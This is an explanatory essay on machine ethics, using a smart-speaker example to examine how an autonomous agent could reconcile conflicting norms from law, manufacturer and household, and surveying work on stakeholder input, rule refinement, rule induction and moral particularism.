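# Designing a shared ethical base for an autonomous agent whose stakeholders disagree

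## The agent, its stakeholders and their norms

An autonomous agent is a machine or program that perceives its surroundings and acts in them on its own. A smart speaker is a simple household example. It listens through a microphone, stores voice recordings and acts on what it picks up, mostly without a person approving each step. Machine ethics is the study of how to get such agents to behave acceptably. One difficulty is that an agent usually serves or affects several parties at once, and they often disagree about what acceptable behaviour is.

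*The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a speaker, made by a company registered in Norway, that collects data from the people around it. The data point to a possible danger to society that could kill many people. The law, the manufacturer and the human user, who represents the household, have each supplied instructions relevant to the case. Each is a stakeholder, meaning a person, group or institution whose ethical views the agent has to take into account, though it is hard to decide who counts as one.

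The speaker can either pass the recording to the authorities or keep it private, so it cannot follow every stakeholder's view when they disagree. Even if every view counts, the designer needs a way to decide which one prevails. Liao and colleagues reject leaving the whole matter to one stakeholder, though it would be simple, because the resulting rules would benefit that stakeholder and underplay everyone else's interests. For example, a company could build a device that reports every offence its owner commits, but they wonder who would buy it. The designer instead needs a shared ethical base, which is a single set of norms, exceptions and procedures for settling conflicts that the agent uses on behalf of all its stakeholders.

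### The six norms

Each stakeholder in the example supplies two norms. In plain words they are:

- **The law:** a device that the manufacturer has made should comply with the law.
- **The law:** doing business legally in Norway requires compliance with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's law on personal data.
- **The household:** a device that collects user data should protect the privacy of its users.
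- **The household:** a device that holds information about a future event that grossly endangers society should report it to the authorities.
- **The manufacturer:** a device that detects information about a possible critical danger ought to collect user data without the users' explicit permission.
- **The manufacturer:** being a registered company in Norway counts as doing business legally in Norway.

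The household's own two norms conflict with each other, since the speaker cannot protect its users' privacy and also hand over what they said. The manufacturer's instruction to collect data without permission also conflicts with the household's privacy norm and both of the law's norms.

Liao and colleagues also treat complying with the law and protecting privacy as incompatible. This is odd, because the GDPR is a law meant to protect people's data. They say only that such incompatibilities follow from what the statements mean. This one is probably best read as a stipulation of the example, and a designer with a real speaker would have to argue for it. They reach a decision for the speaker by comparing the arguments that the norms support.

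### Norms, facts and exceptions

A norm is a rule that sets out what an agent ought to do, what it may do, or what counts as what, under stated conditions. Liao and colleagues write every norm as a conditional, with the conditions before an arrow and the conclusion after it. The household's reporting norm becomes

$$w_3 \Rightarrow^{r}_{H} d_3$$

where $w_3$ is the fact that the speaker has found a threat, $d_3$ is the duty to report it, $H$ marks the household as the owner and $r$ marks the kind of norm. All the norms that one stakeholder supplies make up its normative system, so the household's normative system has two members. The format leaves out how the stakeholder arrived at them. One household might want threats reported because it counts the lives at stake and another out of religious duty, and both would enter the same line.

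There are three kinds of norm. Five of the six norms here are regulative, which means they impose obligations. The sixth, about registration in Norway, is constitutive, which means it makes one thing count as another without obliging anyone to act. The philosopher John Searle described such norms as the link between brute facts, which an observer can check, and institutional facts, which exist only because some rule makes them so. Here the brute fact is that the manufacturer appears in a register, and the institutional fact is that it does business legally in Norway.

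Searle also held that whether one thing counts as another depends on the circumstances. A signature counts as a contract on a document that states the terms, but not on a blank sheet. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) gives a more everyday example, in which leaving a shop with an unpaid item counts as stealing it unless the person is the shop's manager.

In the speaker example, the duty to follow the GDPR arises only when the law's norms are combined with the manufacturer's. The law's GDPR norm applies to companies that do business legally in Norway, but none of the observed facts states that the manufacturer does. Only the manufacturer's own constitutive norm allows the agent to conclude from the register that the manufacturer does business there legally.

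Permissive norms, the third kind, allow an exception to an obligation. None of the six norms is permissive, but Liao and colleagues give a variant that replaces the law's GDPR norm with a permission for the speaker to leave its users' privacy unprotected if the manufacturer does business legally in Norway. In a more familiar case, a professional who owes clients confidentiality may break it when a client threatens to hurt someone.

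Permissions are worth writing down where there are several authorities, as the legal philosopher Eugenio Bulygin pointed out in 1986. When a higher authority expressly permits something, a lower one can no longer prohibit it, as it could have if the higher authority had said nothing. Logicians had long missed this difference by treating permission as only the absence of an obligation to the contrary.

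Which norms apply depends on the context, the facts of the situation in which the agent must choose. In the example the context consists of four brute facts:

- the manufacturer made the speaker;
- the speaker collects user data;
- the data indicate a possible critical danger;
- the manufacturer is a registered company in Norway.

Without the danger, two of the six norms no longer apply, because the speaker has nothing to report and no grounds for collecting data without permission.

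Liao and colleagues treat all norms as defeasible, meaning that they normally hold but give way when an exception applies. Joyce (2020), in *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring*, borrows an example from the philosopher John Horty: people should not eat with their fingers, but if the dish is asparagus, they should. The exception does not make the general rule wrong. Similarly, the household's privacy norm applies on an ordinary evening at home but gives way in the variant with the law's permission.

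The meaning of "giving way" is less settled. On one reading, which Alcaraz sets out, the obligation stays in force and the agent breaches it, even if it had permission to. On the other, the obligation never covered the exceptional case, so there is no breach. The choice between these readings determines whether a household whose recording has gone to the police has grounds for complaint.

### Disagreeing about the situation and disagreeing about the response

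Stakeholders can disagree about what a situation is or about what to do in it. Suppose a smart speaker records someone reading aloud a passage from a crime novel that explains how to poison a reservoir. Two stakeholders may agree that the speaker should report threats but disagree about this case because their norms differ on whether the reading counts as one. An agreed definition of "threat" could settle that dispute. It would not settle the dispute if the plan were real and everyone accepted that it was a threat, but one stakeholder wanted the police alerted and another wanted the household alerted first.

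The six norms contain only disputes about what to do because Liao and colleagues simplify the example. They concede in a footnote that whether something legally constitutes a threat is an institutional fact, open to debate, but they enter it as a brute fact to keep the example short. This simplification would matter a good deal in a real smart speaker, because a microphone picks up only words and somebody has to supply the constitutive norm under which certain words count as a threat.

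Stakeholders who disagree about the situation also tend to disagree about the response. If one stakeholder considers a conversation blasphemous and another does not, the first may conclude that the speaker should call the police and the second that it should do nothing. Stakeholders who share norms and observations may still disagree. Alcaraz cites the philosopher Chaïm Perelman's view that people who oppose each other over a decision have not necessarily made an error of logic, and may differ over which rule applies, which ends matter or how to characterise the facts.

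The phrase "normative conflict" has more than one meaning in this literature. *The Jiminy Advisor* reserves it for a clash over institutional facts, such as whether there has been blasphemy, while most other writers use it for any clash of norms. In *Detection and Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Multi-agent Systems*, Santos, Zahn and colleagues (2018) say that a normative conflict arises whenever fulfilling one norm means violating another, and Joyce uses the phrase just as broadly. It is safer to speak of a "conflict of norms" when two norms apply in the same context and the agent cannot follow both, and to keep "moral dilemma" for a conflict between obligations that remains after all the exceptions have been applied.

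### Implicit and explicit ethical agents

How much of this the speaker has to work out for itself depends on what kind of agent it is. The usual starting point is the philosopher James Moor's classification in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009). Ethical impact agents merely have ethical consequences, as when a digital watch gets its owner to appointments on time. Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations built into their design, usually for safety or security, such as a cash machine that must pay out the right amount or a cockpit device that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. Explicit ethical agents process ethical information about many kinds of situations, decide what to do, and can work out a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. Full ethical agents do this too and also have consciousness, intentionality and free will, as normal adult humans do.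 Moor thought robot ethics should aim at explicit agents, since implicit agents are too modest a goal and full agents might never exist.

Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018), in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, keep the distinction but object to how Moor draws it. He classifies a machine by its internal reasoning, which a regulator generally cannot see. They prefer a test that an outside observer could apply. An implicit agent meets an ethical expectation because it cannot violate it. An explicit agent meets the expectation by judging its own options, so observers can partly predict its conduct from an account of what it treats as ethical, but nobody can guarantee that it will always comply.

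One example is a robotic floor cleaner in a house with a toddler and a staircase. If listing everything the robot could do shows that it never pushes the child down the stairs, the robot is implicitly ethical. In an open environment no such proof is available, so the most one can have is a robot that takes the child into account and generally avoids pushing them down the stairs.

The difference between implicit and explicit agents has legal consequences. When an implicit agent does harm that its design should have prevented, it has malfunctioned, and ordinary product liability applies. For an explicit agent, a bad outcome does not prove a defect, and Dyrkolbotn and colleagues think the law would need something closer to the standard of due care. They say the reason to want an explicit agent is that the norms that matter most are too vague and too sensitive to context to be of much use to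 a machine that cannot interpret them. For example, a car that may never break a traffic rule will not break one to avoid a serious accident.

Liao and colleagues propose adding to the speaker a component called a Jiminy, after the cricket who serves as Pinocchio's conscience. If the speaker has no ethical reasoning of its own, the Jiminy labels its options from outside and the speaker chooses among the permitted ones. Liao and colleagues call this combination an implicit agent, but the Jiminy resolves conflicts between principles while the device is running, which is what an explicit agent does in Moor's description. Whether an agent judges for itself is therefore a separate question from when its disputes are settled.

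### Settling disputes before deployment or during operation

A designer can look for conflicts between norms and remove them before deployment, or let the agent deal with them as they come up. Santos and colleagues found both approaches in their survey of the literature, and concluded that no single method is best for every system. One reason to remove conflicts early is that, as Joyce argues, an agent that starts with a consistent set of norms need not reason about norms while deployed, and can use its computing resources for its task.

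In *Building Jiminy Cricket*, an earlier paper from the same line of work, Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2019) tied the choice to Moor's types of agent. They accepted that the designer of an implicit agent could painstakingly combine the stakeholders' concerns by hand into a single ethical theory. For an explicit agent, which uses its autonomy to make moral decisions, they held that these concerns could not be combined in advance.

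The later work needed a different reason for not settling the stakeholders' disputes beforehand, because it also uses the Jiminy for implicit agents and because the Jiminy only handles kinds of situation that the stakeholders have already identified. In the extended abstract of *The Jiminy Advisor*, Liao, Pardo and colleagues give the reason that stakeholders can change over an agent's lifetime. With the Jiminy, people can add or remove stakeholders, widen or narrow the range of sensitive situations, and trace which stakeholder supported which decision. The 2019 paper had assumed nearly the opposite, that each stakeholder's values would stay the same for as long as the agent was in use.

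If the stakeholders' lists of norms are kept separate, then when a household sells its smart speaker, someone can replace the old owner's norms with the new owner's and leave the rest alone. If the designer had merged the lists into a single table of verdicts, it would be hard to tell which entries to change. This is a good reason to keep the lists separate. It is a weaker reason to make the speaker reason on the spot, because the manufacturer could keep the separate lists on its own servers, recompute the table after each sale and send the result to the device.

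The number of contexts is a harder problem. Ten yes-or-no facts allow 1,024 contexts and thirty allow more than a billion, so writing out a verdict for each soon becomes impractical. A speaker that reasons during operation has to deal only with the context it is in.

Reasoning during operation also has drawbacks, which Alcaraz acknowledges in a thesis that builds on the Jiminy. It requires heavy computation. The Jiminy cannot handle uncertainty, and it chooses an action beforehand without adapting to the consequences, which can make its behaviour short-sighted. It also keeps a model of each stakeholder inside the system, where sensitive information may leak out. Finally, it can use only what stakeholders have made explicit, and some may be reluctant to provide this information for a device in someone else's kitchen.

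## Choosing the stakeholders and collecting their norms

The smart speaker example starts with three stakeholders and six finished norms. In a real design, someone first has to decide who counts as a stakeholder, for example by including the manufacturer but not a neighbour visiting for dinner, and then find out which norms each stakeholder holds.

Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, splits this work into three choices: whose views count (standing), how to find out what those views are (measurement), and how to combine them into one view that a machine can act on, for instance by voting (aggregation).

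Baum argues that society has no single ethical view for a machine to follow, but many, depending on how the designer makes the three choices. He is arguing against the common hope that designers can avoid imposing their own morals by building a machine that follows the views of society as a whole. The designer cannot leave these choices to the machine either, because a machine that asked people who should count would already need a list of people to ask. Countries had the same problem when deciding whether women could vote. Women in the United States and elsewhere first got that right when men voted for it.

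This argument succeeds against designers who want to stay out of ethics altogether, but it is weaker against those who simply think people should have a say in decisions that affect them. Baum concedes that consulting people can reduce how much designers impose their own views, which is roughly the purpose of a shared ethical base.

### Whose views count

Baum's main example is the self-driving car. One study he cites found that energy use per mile varied by 13% depending on how the software drove the car. Passengers may like to go fast, but nearly everyone else benefits if the car saves energy. A car that learns its driving style from its passengers therefore gives standing only to them.

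A smart speaker that takes its norms from the household leaves out guests in the same way, although its microphone picks them up too. If the person plotting the attack lives there, that person's norms also count. Baum considers excluding dangerous people, as some democracies do with convicted felons, but he points out that somebody would have to define who is dangerous and that ideas about madness have changed a great deal over time.

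Children are a harder case for a household device. About a quarter of the world's population is under 15, and elections leave children out on the grounds that they lack the judgement to vote. Baum thinks leaving them out may not matter much as long as their parents have standing, because parents invest so much in their children's success. That seems reasonable for a school budget but less convincing for a microphone in a teenager's bedroom, because she may want privacy from her parents.

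Suppose a mother, a father and their fifteen-year-old daughter disagree about whether the speaker should keep recordings from the daughter's room. The mother, who set up the account, wants to keep them, and the other two want to delete them. The manufacturer also wants to keep them, but the law requires deletion. If the designer treats the household as one voice and asks the account holder, keeping the recordings wins by two to one. If each family member counts separately, deletion wins by three to two. If the household remains one voice but the designer determines its position by a family vote, deletion wins by two to one.

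Nobody's views change between these versions, and a simple majority decides each one. The versions differ only in who counts as a stakeholder and how their norms are measured. A designer is unlikely to give the law just one vote in five, but the same thing can happen under subtler methods.

Treating a household as a single stakeholder can also hide who disagrees with whom. The household's norms on privacy and on reporting threats may conflict because the daughter supplied the first and her parents the second, but the designer would see only one confused stakeholder. In that case, asking the household to choose between the norms means asking either the daughter or her parents to give way.

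### How to find out what people think

Even one person's views can be hard to measure. Baum imagines an environmentalist who likes to drive fast. If her car learned from her driving, it would go fast, but if it learned from a questionnaire, it would save energy. Either could be considered her true view. The same problem arises with someone who insists that privacy matters but has never opened the smart speaker's privacy settings.

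Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how people value future gains and losses compared with present ones. Their discount rates ranged from −6%, which means the future counts for more than the present, to infinity, which means it counts for nothing. Some of the spread arose because the studies asked about different things, such as money and health, but Baum attributes much of it to the measurement methods.

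One proposed remedy is to use the views that people would hold if they had thought everything through. Baum doubts that reflection reliably improves people's views. He cites the philosopher David Benatar, who reasoned carefully and concluded that it is wrong to have children, a view that would end humanity if everyone acted on it. One example is weak evidence, and Baum leaves open whether such cases are outliers. Somebody would also have to decide how long the imagined reflection lasts and whether people do it alone or in a group.

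People can also game the measurement of norms. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from the Twitter users who talked to it, and a vocal minority taught it obscenities. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, warns that people could also manipulate society's actual values, which would bias any AI system that follows those values.

### Three ways to collect norms

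Suppose a designer wants to know when the speaker may pass on a recording. The designer could play the family a list of recordings and ask whether the speaker may pass on each one. Another option is to ask what the family cares about and, if the answer is "privacy", work with experts to turn that into rules. The designer could also infer a rule from which recordings the family has shared or deleted in the past.

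Stakeholders can easily give verdicts on concrete cases because they don't need a theory to judge them, but a list of verdicts doesn't cover new cases that differ from the listed ones. Principles cover far more cases but are too vague for a machine to follow until somebody refines them. Inferring norms from past decisions takes almost no effort from the stakeholders, though they may not recognise the result as something they believe.

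### Refining principles with experts

The most fully described method for refining principles comes from Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022), in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*. They call the results SLEEC rules, after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms behind them, and illustrate the method with a robot that helps people get dressed. It has five stages:

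1. Identify high-level principles, such as dignity, autonomy and the avoidance of harm.
2. Match the principles to what the agent is able to do, and write preliminary rules.
3. Identify the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural concerns that these raise.
4. Look for conflicts, and resolve those that can be resolved.
5. Label the issues, assess their impact and extend the preliminary rules into more complex ones, using a logic in which new facts can cancel earlier conclusions.

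Townsend and colleagues use dignity in adult care to show how a principle becomes a rule. A robot cannot act on the word "dignity" alone. English care regulations make it more specific by requiring care services to ensure their users' privacy, autonomy, independence and involvement in the community. From these requirements, the researchers derive an instruction that a machine could follow: protect the confidentiality of sensitive personal information about the user when dealing with others, unless the user permits disclosure.

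Dignity also leads to quite different instructions under the other kinds of norm. The social instruction is to address people by their preferred title, such as Professor or Rabbi. The ethical one is to let people do what they have said they prefer to do themselves, such as making their own tea. The empathetic one is to arrange the place so the person can move about easily, for example by leaving doors open. The cultural one is to help with religious vestments as part of the care routine.

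Two of these instructions could easily conflict in a robot that helps people dress. An open door helps the user move around but gives them little privacy while they are undressed. An obvious fix is to leave doors open unless the user is undressed. Both instructions came from the principle of dignity, so agreeing on that principle would not have prevented the conflict.

Townsend and colleagues call the consideration behind an "unless" a defeater. They distinguish defeaters that supply a reason on the other side from those that undermine the connection between the original reason and its conclusion. The user's permission is probably best understood as the second kind. The robot keeps information confidential for the user's sake, and that reason no longer supports silence once the user agrees to disclosure. A threat to kill many people is the first kind. The speaker's owner still has an interest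 in privacy, but the threat is a strong reason to report.

This matters for the smart speaker because the current confidentiality rule has only one exception. A speaker that followed it would keep the threat secret unless the person who made the threat agreed to disclosure. The designer would need to add a second exception, for information about a grave danger to others, and then ask the stakeholders how grave the danger must be.

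Experts cannot deduce these clauses from the principles. Townsend and colleagues say that applying a principle always takes judgement and may require revising the principle itself. A privacy lawyer and a police officer would presumably write different exceptions to the same confidentiality rule, so choosing the experts partly decides whose views count.

Townsend and colleagues want stakeholders to take part throughout, mainly because this makes the procedure legitimate. They do not assume that talking will produce agreement, since it can also expose deeper disagreements, and they think people may have to live with some moral conflicts. They present the method as a proof of concept and set aside many questions about whether organisations could carry it out.

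### Inferring norms from past decisions

Writing rules by hand takes a lot of work, and Alcaraz suggests that the exceptions may be even harder to write than the norms. A designer needs both the reasons that switch a norm off and those that switch it back on. Alcaraz therefore developed ARIA, an algorithm that extracts such reasons from data through rule induction, which means working out rules from examples.

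ARIA starts from cases described by attributes and treats each attribute-value pair as an argument. For a smart speaker, the arguments might include "the room is a bedroom" and "the voice belongs to a visitor". An attribute such as loudness has too many possible values, so Alcaraz divided continuous attributes into six intervals in his tests. The algorithm produces what he calls the universal graph, which shows the arguments and the attacks between them. A contextual graph covers a single case. Alcaraz also built a version in which arguments can support each other as well as attack.

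For example, a family might usually delete recordings from the bedroom, but keep them if there was a loud crash, unless the crash came from a film. In such a graph, "there was a crash" would attack the reason for deleting the recording, and "a film was playing" would attack the crash argument, so the reason for deletion would hold again. Nobody in the family would have to write down either exception.

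Alcaraz compared the accuracy of several versions of ARIA with that of a support vector machine, a standard statistical classifier, on a range of datasets, and separately examined the explanations ARIA generated. For a shared ethical base, the explanations would be worth some loss of accuracy, because stakeholders can read a graph of reasons and object to one of them, which they can hardly do with a classifier that only outputs a verdict.

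Even perfectly accurate rules would only reproduce past decisions. If a family never noticed that the speaker was storing bedroom recordings, its failure to delete them would look like approval. The fast-driving environmentalist is an example of the same problem. Past decisions also offer little guidance in the case that matters most, because very few households have ever had to decide what to do about a recorded threat to society.

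### Asking the public about a model's rules

AI developers have tried some of these methods with the public. Anthropic (2023), which makes the Claude models, asked about 1,000 Americans to help choose rules for a chatbot. Participants could vote on existing principles or add their own, and the company turned the results into a list of 75 principles. Participants broadly agreed with most of the 1,127 statements they contributed, although the voters fell into two groups.

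OpenAI instead asked people to judge examples. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes its survey of about 1,000 people on the Model Spec, the company's written rules for how its models should behave. The participants lived in 19 countries, about a third in the United States, and all could read English. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 chatbot requests on contested subjects and explained the rankings, but did not review the rules. OpenAI then had one of its models, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Model Spec.

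People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, and the company accepts that this probably influenced how the model interpreted the rules. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training and not from the Model Spec.

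The wording changed modestly. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), the old rule allowed "general" persuasive political content that did not manipulate a person or group by exploiting their characteristics. The new rule allows political content for a broad or unspecified audience on the same condition, and adds that this applies to any politician, party or campaign.

Participants had standing, in Baum's sense, but OpenAI kept a veto and did not make two bigger changes that they also supported. Many wanted the models to write more tailored political content, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. A large share wanted erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI postponed until it had done more work on safeguards.

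OpenAI reasonably argues in its defence that people who judge one conversation at a time cannot see what would happen if a model wrote millions of tailored political messages. But judging single conversations is also a weakness of the method, because a preference for one answer over another does not establish what someone thinks of a general rule. OpenAI did not go back and ask the participants about its final proposals.

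The survey also collected participants' reasons. A follow-up paper, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), published about 15,000 criteria that participants had rated or written for judging the answers to 986 requests. Some of the criteria conflict. For example, one request came from a manager who thought women were too emotional for leadership and wanted to avoid hiring them without getting sued. Participants favoured stating a clear moral objection, but they also favoured a neutral tone that did not scold.

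The scoring method favored criteria that more people had rated. Hitzig and colleagues multiplied each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who had rated it. Each criterion written by a participant was rated only by that participant, so its multiplier was 1. A criterion that the researchers supplied and 16 people rated had a multiplier of 2, so it would count twice as much as a participant's own criterion with the same average rating.

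Hitzig and colleagues also made a shorter version with at most four compatible criteria per request, which they acknowledge often reflects the dominant views among the participants. In the hiring case, the short list includes a warning about legal risks and a challenge to the stereotype, but leaves out the moral objection and the neutral tone. In a later test, the short version predicted people's rankings about as well as the full one. A designer whose agent has to act on behalf of people who disagree should still keep the full list, because the short one no longer records that they disagreed about whether to object.

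## Why separate lists of rules fail on unforeseen cases

The simplest way to use the stakeholders' norms is to have each stakeholder fill in a table. The designer lists situations the smart speaker might encounter, and each stakeholder ticks what the speaker should do in each. In the version Liao and colleagues describe, the choices are to alert the authorities, alert the household or alert nobody. When a situation arises, the speaker finds the matching row and takes the ticked action.

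A designer can collect the answers through a website. The Moral Machine experiment did something similar by asking people to choose between two outcomes in each of a series of traffic dilemmas. Every answer amounts to a small rule. *Finding Common Ground for Incoherent Horn Expressions* (Ozaki, Rehman and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rule that a car should crash into a barrier if its passengers are a dog and a cat and the pedestrian is an elderly woman.

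Liao and colleagues consider tables inefficient because someone has to specify the situations in advance and usually has to keep them few. A short table therefore leaves out many situations.

### Counting the situations

Suppose the speaker describes every situation by twenty yes-or-no features, such as whether a child is in the room, whether the television is on and whether anyone has mentioned a weapon. That gives $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, possible situations. A household that fills in 100 rows covers about 0.01% of them.

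This figure makes the table look worse than it is. Many combinations never occur, and a household would start with ordinary evenings, so 100 well-chosen rows might cover most of what the speaker hears in a year. But people will mostly leave out rare situations, such as a plot to kill many people.

The household could write shorter rules instead. A rule that mentions only three features applies whatever the other seventeen are, so it covers $2^{17}$, or 131,072, situations. But broad rules conflict with each other. Suppose the household requires an alert when three particular features are present, and the manufacturer forbids one when three different features are present. All six features are present in $2^{14}$, or 16,384, situations, and the speaker cannot obey both rules in any of them. If the two rules share one feature, such as a possible threat, they conflict in twice as many situations.

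Adding rules covers more situations but creates more conflicts. Suppose the stakeholders supply six rules, each depending on three features that no other rule mentions, and three of the rules require an alert while three forbid it. No rule applies in 470,596 situations, about 45% of the total. In another 114,244, about 11%, at least one rule requires an alert and at least one forbids it, which leaves the speaker with clear instructions in fewer than half of the situations.

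Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, calls an agent "ethically complete" if it can deal ethically with all situations, including those its designer did not anticipate. He thinks agents with rules chosen in advance will struggle to meet this standard. He describes a project that used mathematical proof to check that an autonomous aircraft would choose the plan with the fewest ethical violations, but objects that the method assumes a single, foreseen context.

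### A play that sounds like a plot

Three friends are rehearsing a play in the living room. Their characters are planning to bomb a crowded railway station, and the acting is convincing. The smart speaker picks up several voices, a target and a date. None of the stakeholders considered rehearsals when they wrote their norms, so this case is unforeseen. The case can go wrong in three ways.

**No rule applies.** Suppose the household's table has one row for a threat in a film, with the verdict "no alert", and another for residents planning an attack, with the verdict "alert the authorities". Neither row fits the rehearsal, because it is not a film and two of the actors are guests rather than residents. In Liao and colleagues' design, the agent falls back on its default program when no stakeholder regards a situation as sensitive. This speaker's default is to keep storing what it hears, so it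 stores the rehearsal, although nobody decided that it should.

**A rule can apply in a case where the reason for it does not.** The household presumably wants threats reported in order to save lives, and the play threatens nobody. But if the smart speaker judges only by the words it hears, it will call the police anyway.

The original example avoids this failure by taking the threat as given, but in practice machines often cannot tell whether a rule's condition holds. *Dealing with ethical conflicts in autonomous agents and multi-agent systems* (Belloni, Berger and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of the rule in humanitarian law that armed forces must distinguish combatants from civilians. A machine can hardly follow this rule because many of the features that separate the two groups depend on context. Telling a threat from a line in a play also depends on context.

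**Two stakeholders' rules contradict each other.** The rehearsal also triggers the familiar conflict between the manufacturer's norm on collecting data and the household's norm on privacy. This contradiction rests on a mistake, since the manufacturer's norm applies only when there is a danger. Other contradictions remain even when nobody has misunderstood the situation. Belloni and colleagues describe a medical monitoring system that detects risky behaviour in a patient who has told it not to invade his privacy. The system has to decide whether to warn the physician.

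A contradiction can also make the rest of a rule system unreliable. Nallur reports that researchers who built early "ethical governors", modules that approve or block an agent's plans, found it hard to guarantee the agent's behaviour when there were even simple contradictions. This could happen because, in classical logic, any statement follows from two contradictory premises. A program that uses this logic and can derive both "record" and "do not record" can also derive an unrelated instruction, such as "call the fire brigade".

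Filling in every row would not solve the problem of the play. If none of the twenty features records whether people are reading from a script, the rehearsal and a real plot can fall in the same row, and any verdict the household gives that row will be wrong for one of them. The designer can add the missing feature later, but this doubles the table to 2,097,152 rows. Someone then has to check whether each verdict collected so far still holds for both scripted and unscripted speech.

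### What a list of verdicts leaves out

The person who filled in the household's table would probably know what to do about the rehearsal because she knows why she gave her answers, but the table contains only the answers. If each row has two possible verdicts and she has filled in 100 rows, there are $2^{1,048,476}$ ways to complete the table, all consistent with what she has told the designer.

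For example, her "no alert" tick for films does not show why she chose it. She may have chosen it because the characters in a film are not really planning anything, in which case the speaker should ignore the play too. Or she may dislike being interrupted while watching television, which has no bearing on the play.

The designer could tell the speaker to use the most similar row when none fits exactly. But the rehearsal may well have more in common with a real plot than with a film, since the voices are live and the television is off. A speaker that counted shared features would call the police. It would need to give the script more weight than the television, and the reasons behind the verdicts determine that weight. An algorithm such as Alcaraz's ARIA might infer those reasons from past cases, but only if the script had affected the verdict in some of them.

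The best-known example of this problem comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles or toy cars. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2025) discusses a version in which somebody in the park is badly hurt and an ambulance needs to drive in. An ambulance is certainly a vehicle, and the ban exists because vehicles can endanger people on foot, but the ambulance should obviously go in. Szabo and Modgil say the driver ought to realise that the rule is mistaken and break it.

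"Mistaken" is perhaps too strong. An ambulance can run people over like any other vehicle, so the reason for the ban still holds, but the injured person's need matters more. A driver who understands this will enter the park slowly. The rehearsal is different because the reason for reporting is absent, so nothing weighs against the actors' privacy. Someone who knew only the rules "no vehicles" and "report threats" could not tell that these cases call for different treatment.

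Szabo and Modgil also mention Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. A rescue robot that took this law literally might stop a bystander from cutting into a disaster victim's throat, even if the cut was an emergency tracheostomy to let the victim breathe.

They suggest that an agent should trust rule-based ethics less when a situation is novel. This is sensible advice for the ambulance driver, who can see that something unusual is happening. It is less useful to the speaker, because the rehearsal sounds exactly like what the household told it to listen for.

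### Writing the exceptions into the rules

Perhaps the stakeholders can learn from their mistakes. After the police interrupt the rehearsal, the household could change its norm to "report threats, unless people are rehearsing a play". The philosopher R. M. Hare described moral learning in roughly this way in 1952. On his account, people start with simple rules and gradually get the qualifications right, ending up with more complex rules that handle the exceptions.

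John Horty, the philosopher who gave the asparagus example, objected to this strategy in 1994. According to Ozaki and colleagues, he relied on David Touretzky's earlier work on computer reasoning, which held that a knowledge-based system has to be easy to update. If people must rewrite old rules whenever they discover a new exception, the rules become unwieldy and too difficult to update.

The speaker has only six norms, but Horty's worry already applies. A threat triggers two of them, the household's norm on reporting and the manufacturer's norm on collecting data. The exception for rehearsals has to be added to both norms, and the household and the manufacturer both have to agree to it.

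The exceptions may also need exceptions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* describes this as not unusual in ethics. For instance, a group of real plotters could pretend to rehearse a play. Ozaki and colleagues give a milder example, in which a police robot finds someone smoking where it is forbidden. Under one rule, the robot must call the police about illegal activity, but under another, it must call the parents if the offender is a child. A further rule could require it to call the police after all if the child is unsupervised.

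Horty proposed instead leaving the general rule unchanged and letting a more specific obligation override it. Ozaki and colleagues defend an approach closer to Hare's, and prove that a program can efficiently write exceptions into certain kinds of rules. But they concede that this does not solve the larger problem, because there are unlimited possible exceptions and people do not think of them ahead of time.

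For unforeseen cases, this concession matters more than the choice between Hare and Horty. Both approaches help with the second rehearsal but not the first, because Hare's learner adds an exception only after discovering it, and Horty's more specific obligation cannot override anything until somebody writes it down.

The Jiminy has the same limit. Liao and colleagues reply that legislators do not predict every danger to society either, and that people can amend laws and norms afterwards. The comparison is partly fair, but judges and police officers can interpret a law before anyone amends it, whereas the speaker may call the police before any person has considered the case.

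### Whether any finite set of rules could be enough

Moral particularists, who deny that moral judgement depends on principles, give reasons to doubt that even a large team could eventually collect all the exceptions to a set of rules. Jonathan Dancy, who has done most to defend a radical form of the view, sets it out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Moral Particularism*.

Dancy starts from what he calls the holism of reasons, the claim that a fact can be a reason for something in one case and no reason, or even a reason against it, in another. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the same appearance is a reason to believe it is blue. Dancy thinks moral reasons can vary like this too. Wiping the sweat off someone's brow is considerate, and usually that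 is a reason to do it, but not when the person is a torturer at work.

Someone who wants a reliable principle can reply by adding conditions. A promise gives you a reason to act, as long as the act is not immoral. But someone may have forced you to promise, so the principle also needs a condition about duress. Dancy sees no obvious point where this process has to stop.

He also argues that a complete list of conditions would not be what people were looking for. You keep a promise because you made it. The absence of duress lets the promise count, but it is not a further reason to keep it. Similarly, you call the police about a plot because people may die, and the fact that nobody is rehearsing a play only lets that reason count.

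Dancy concludes that moral thought can do without a stock of principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) describes a more specific claim, Richard Holton's "principled particularism." Holton allows that there is a principle behind every moral truth, but denies that any finite set of principles could explain them all. If he is right, the speaker's stakeholders could keep writing principles forever and still miss some cases.

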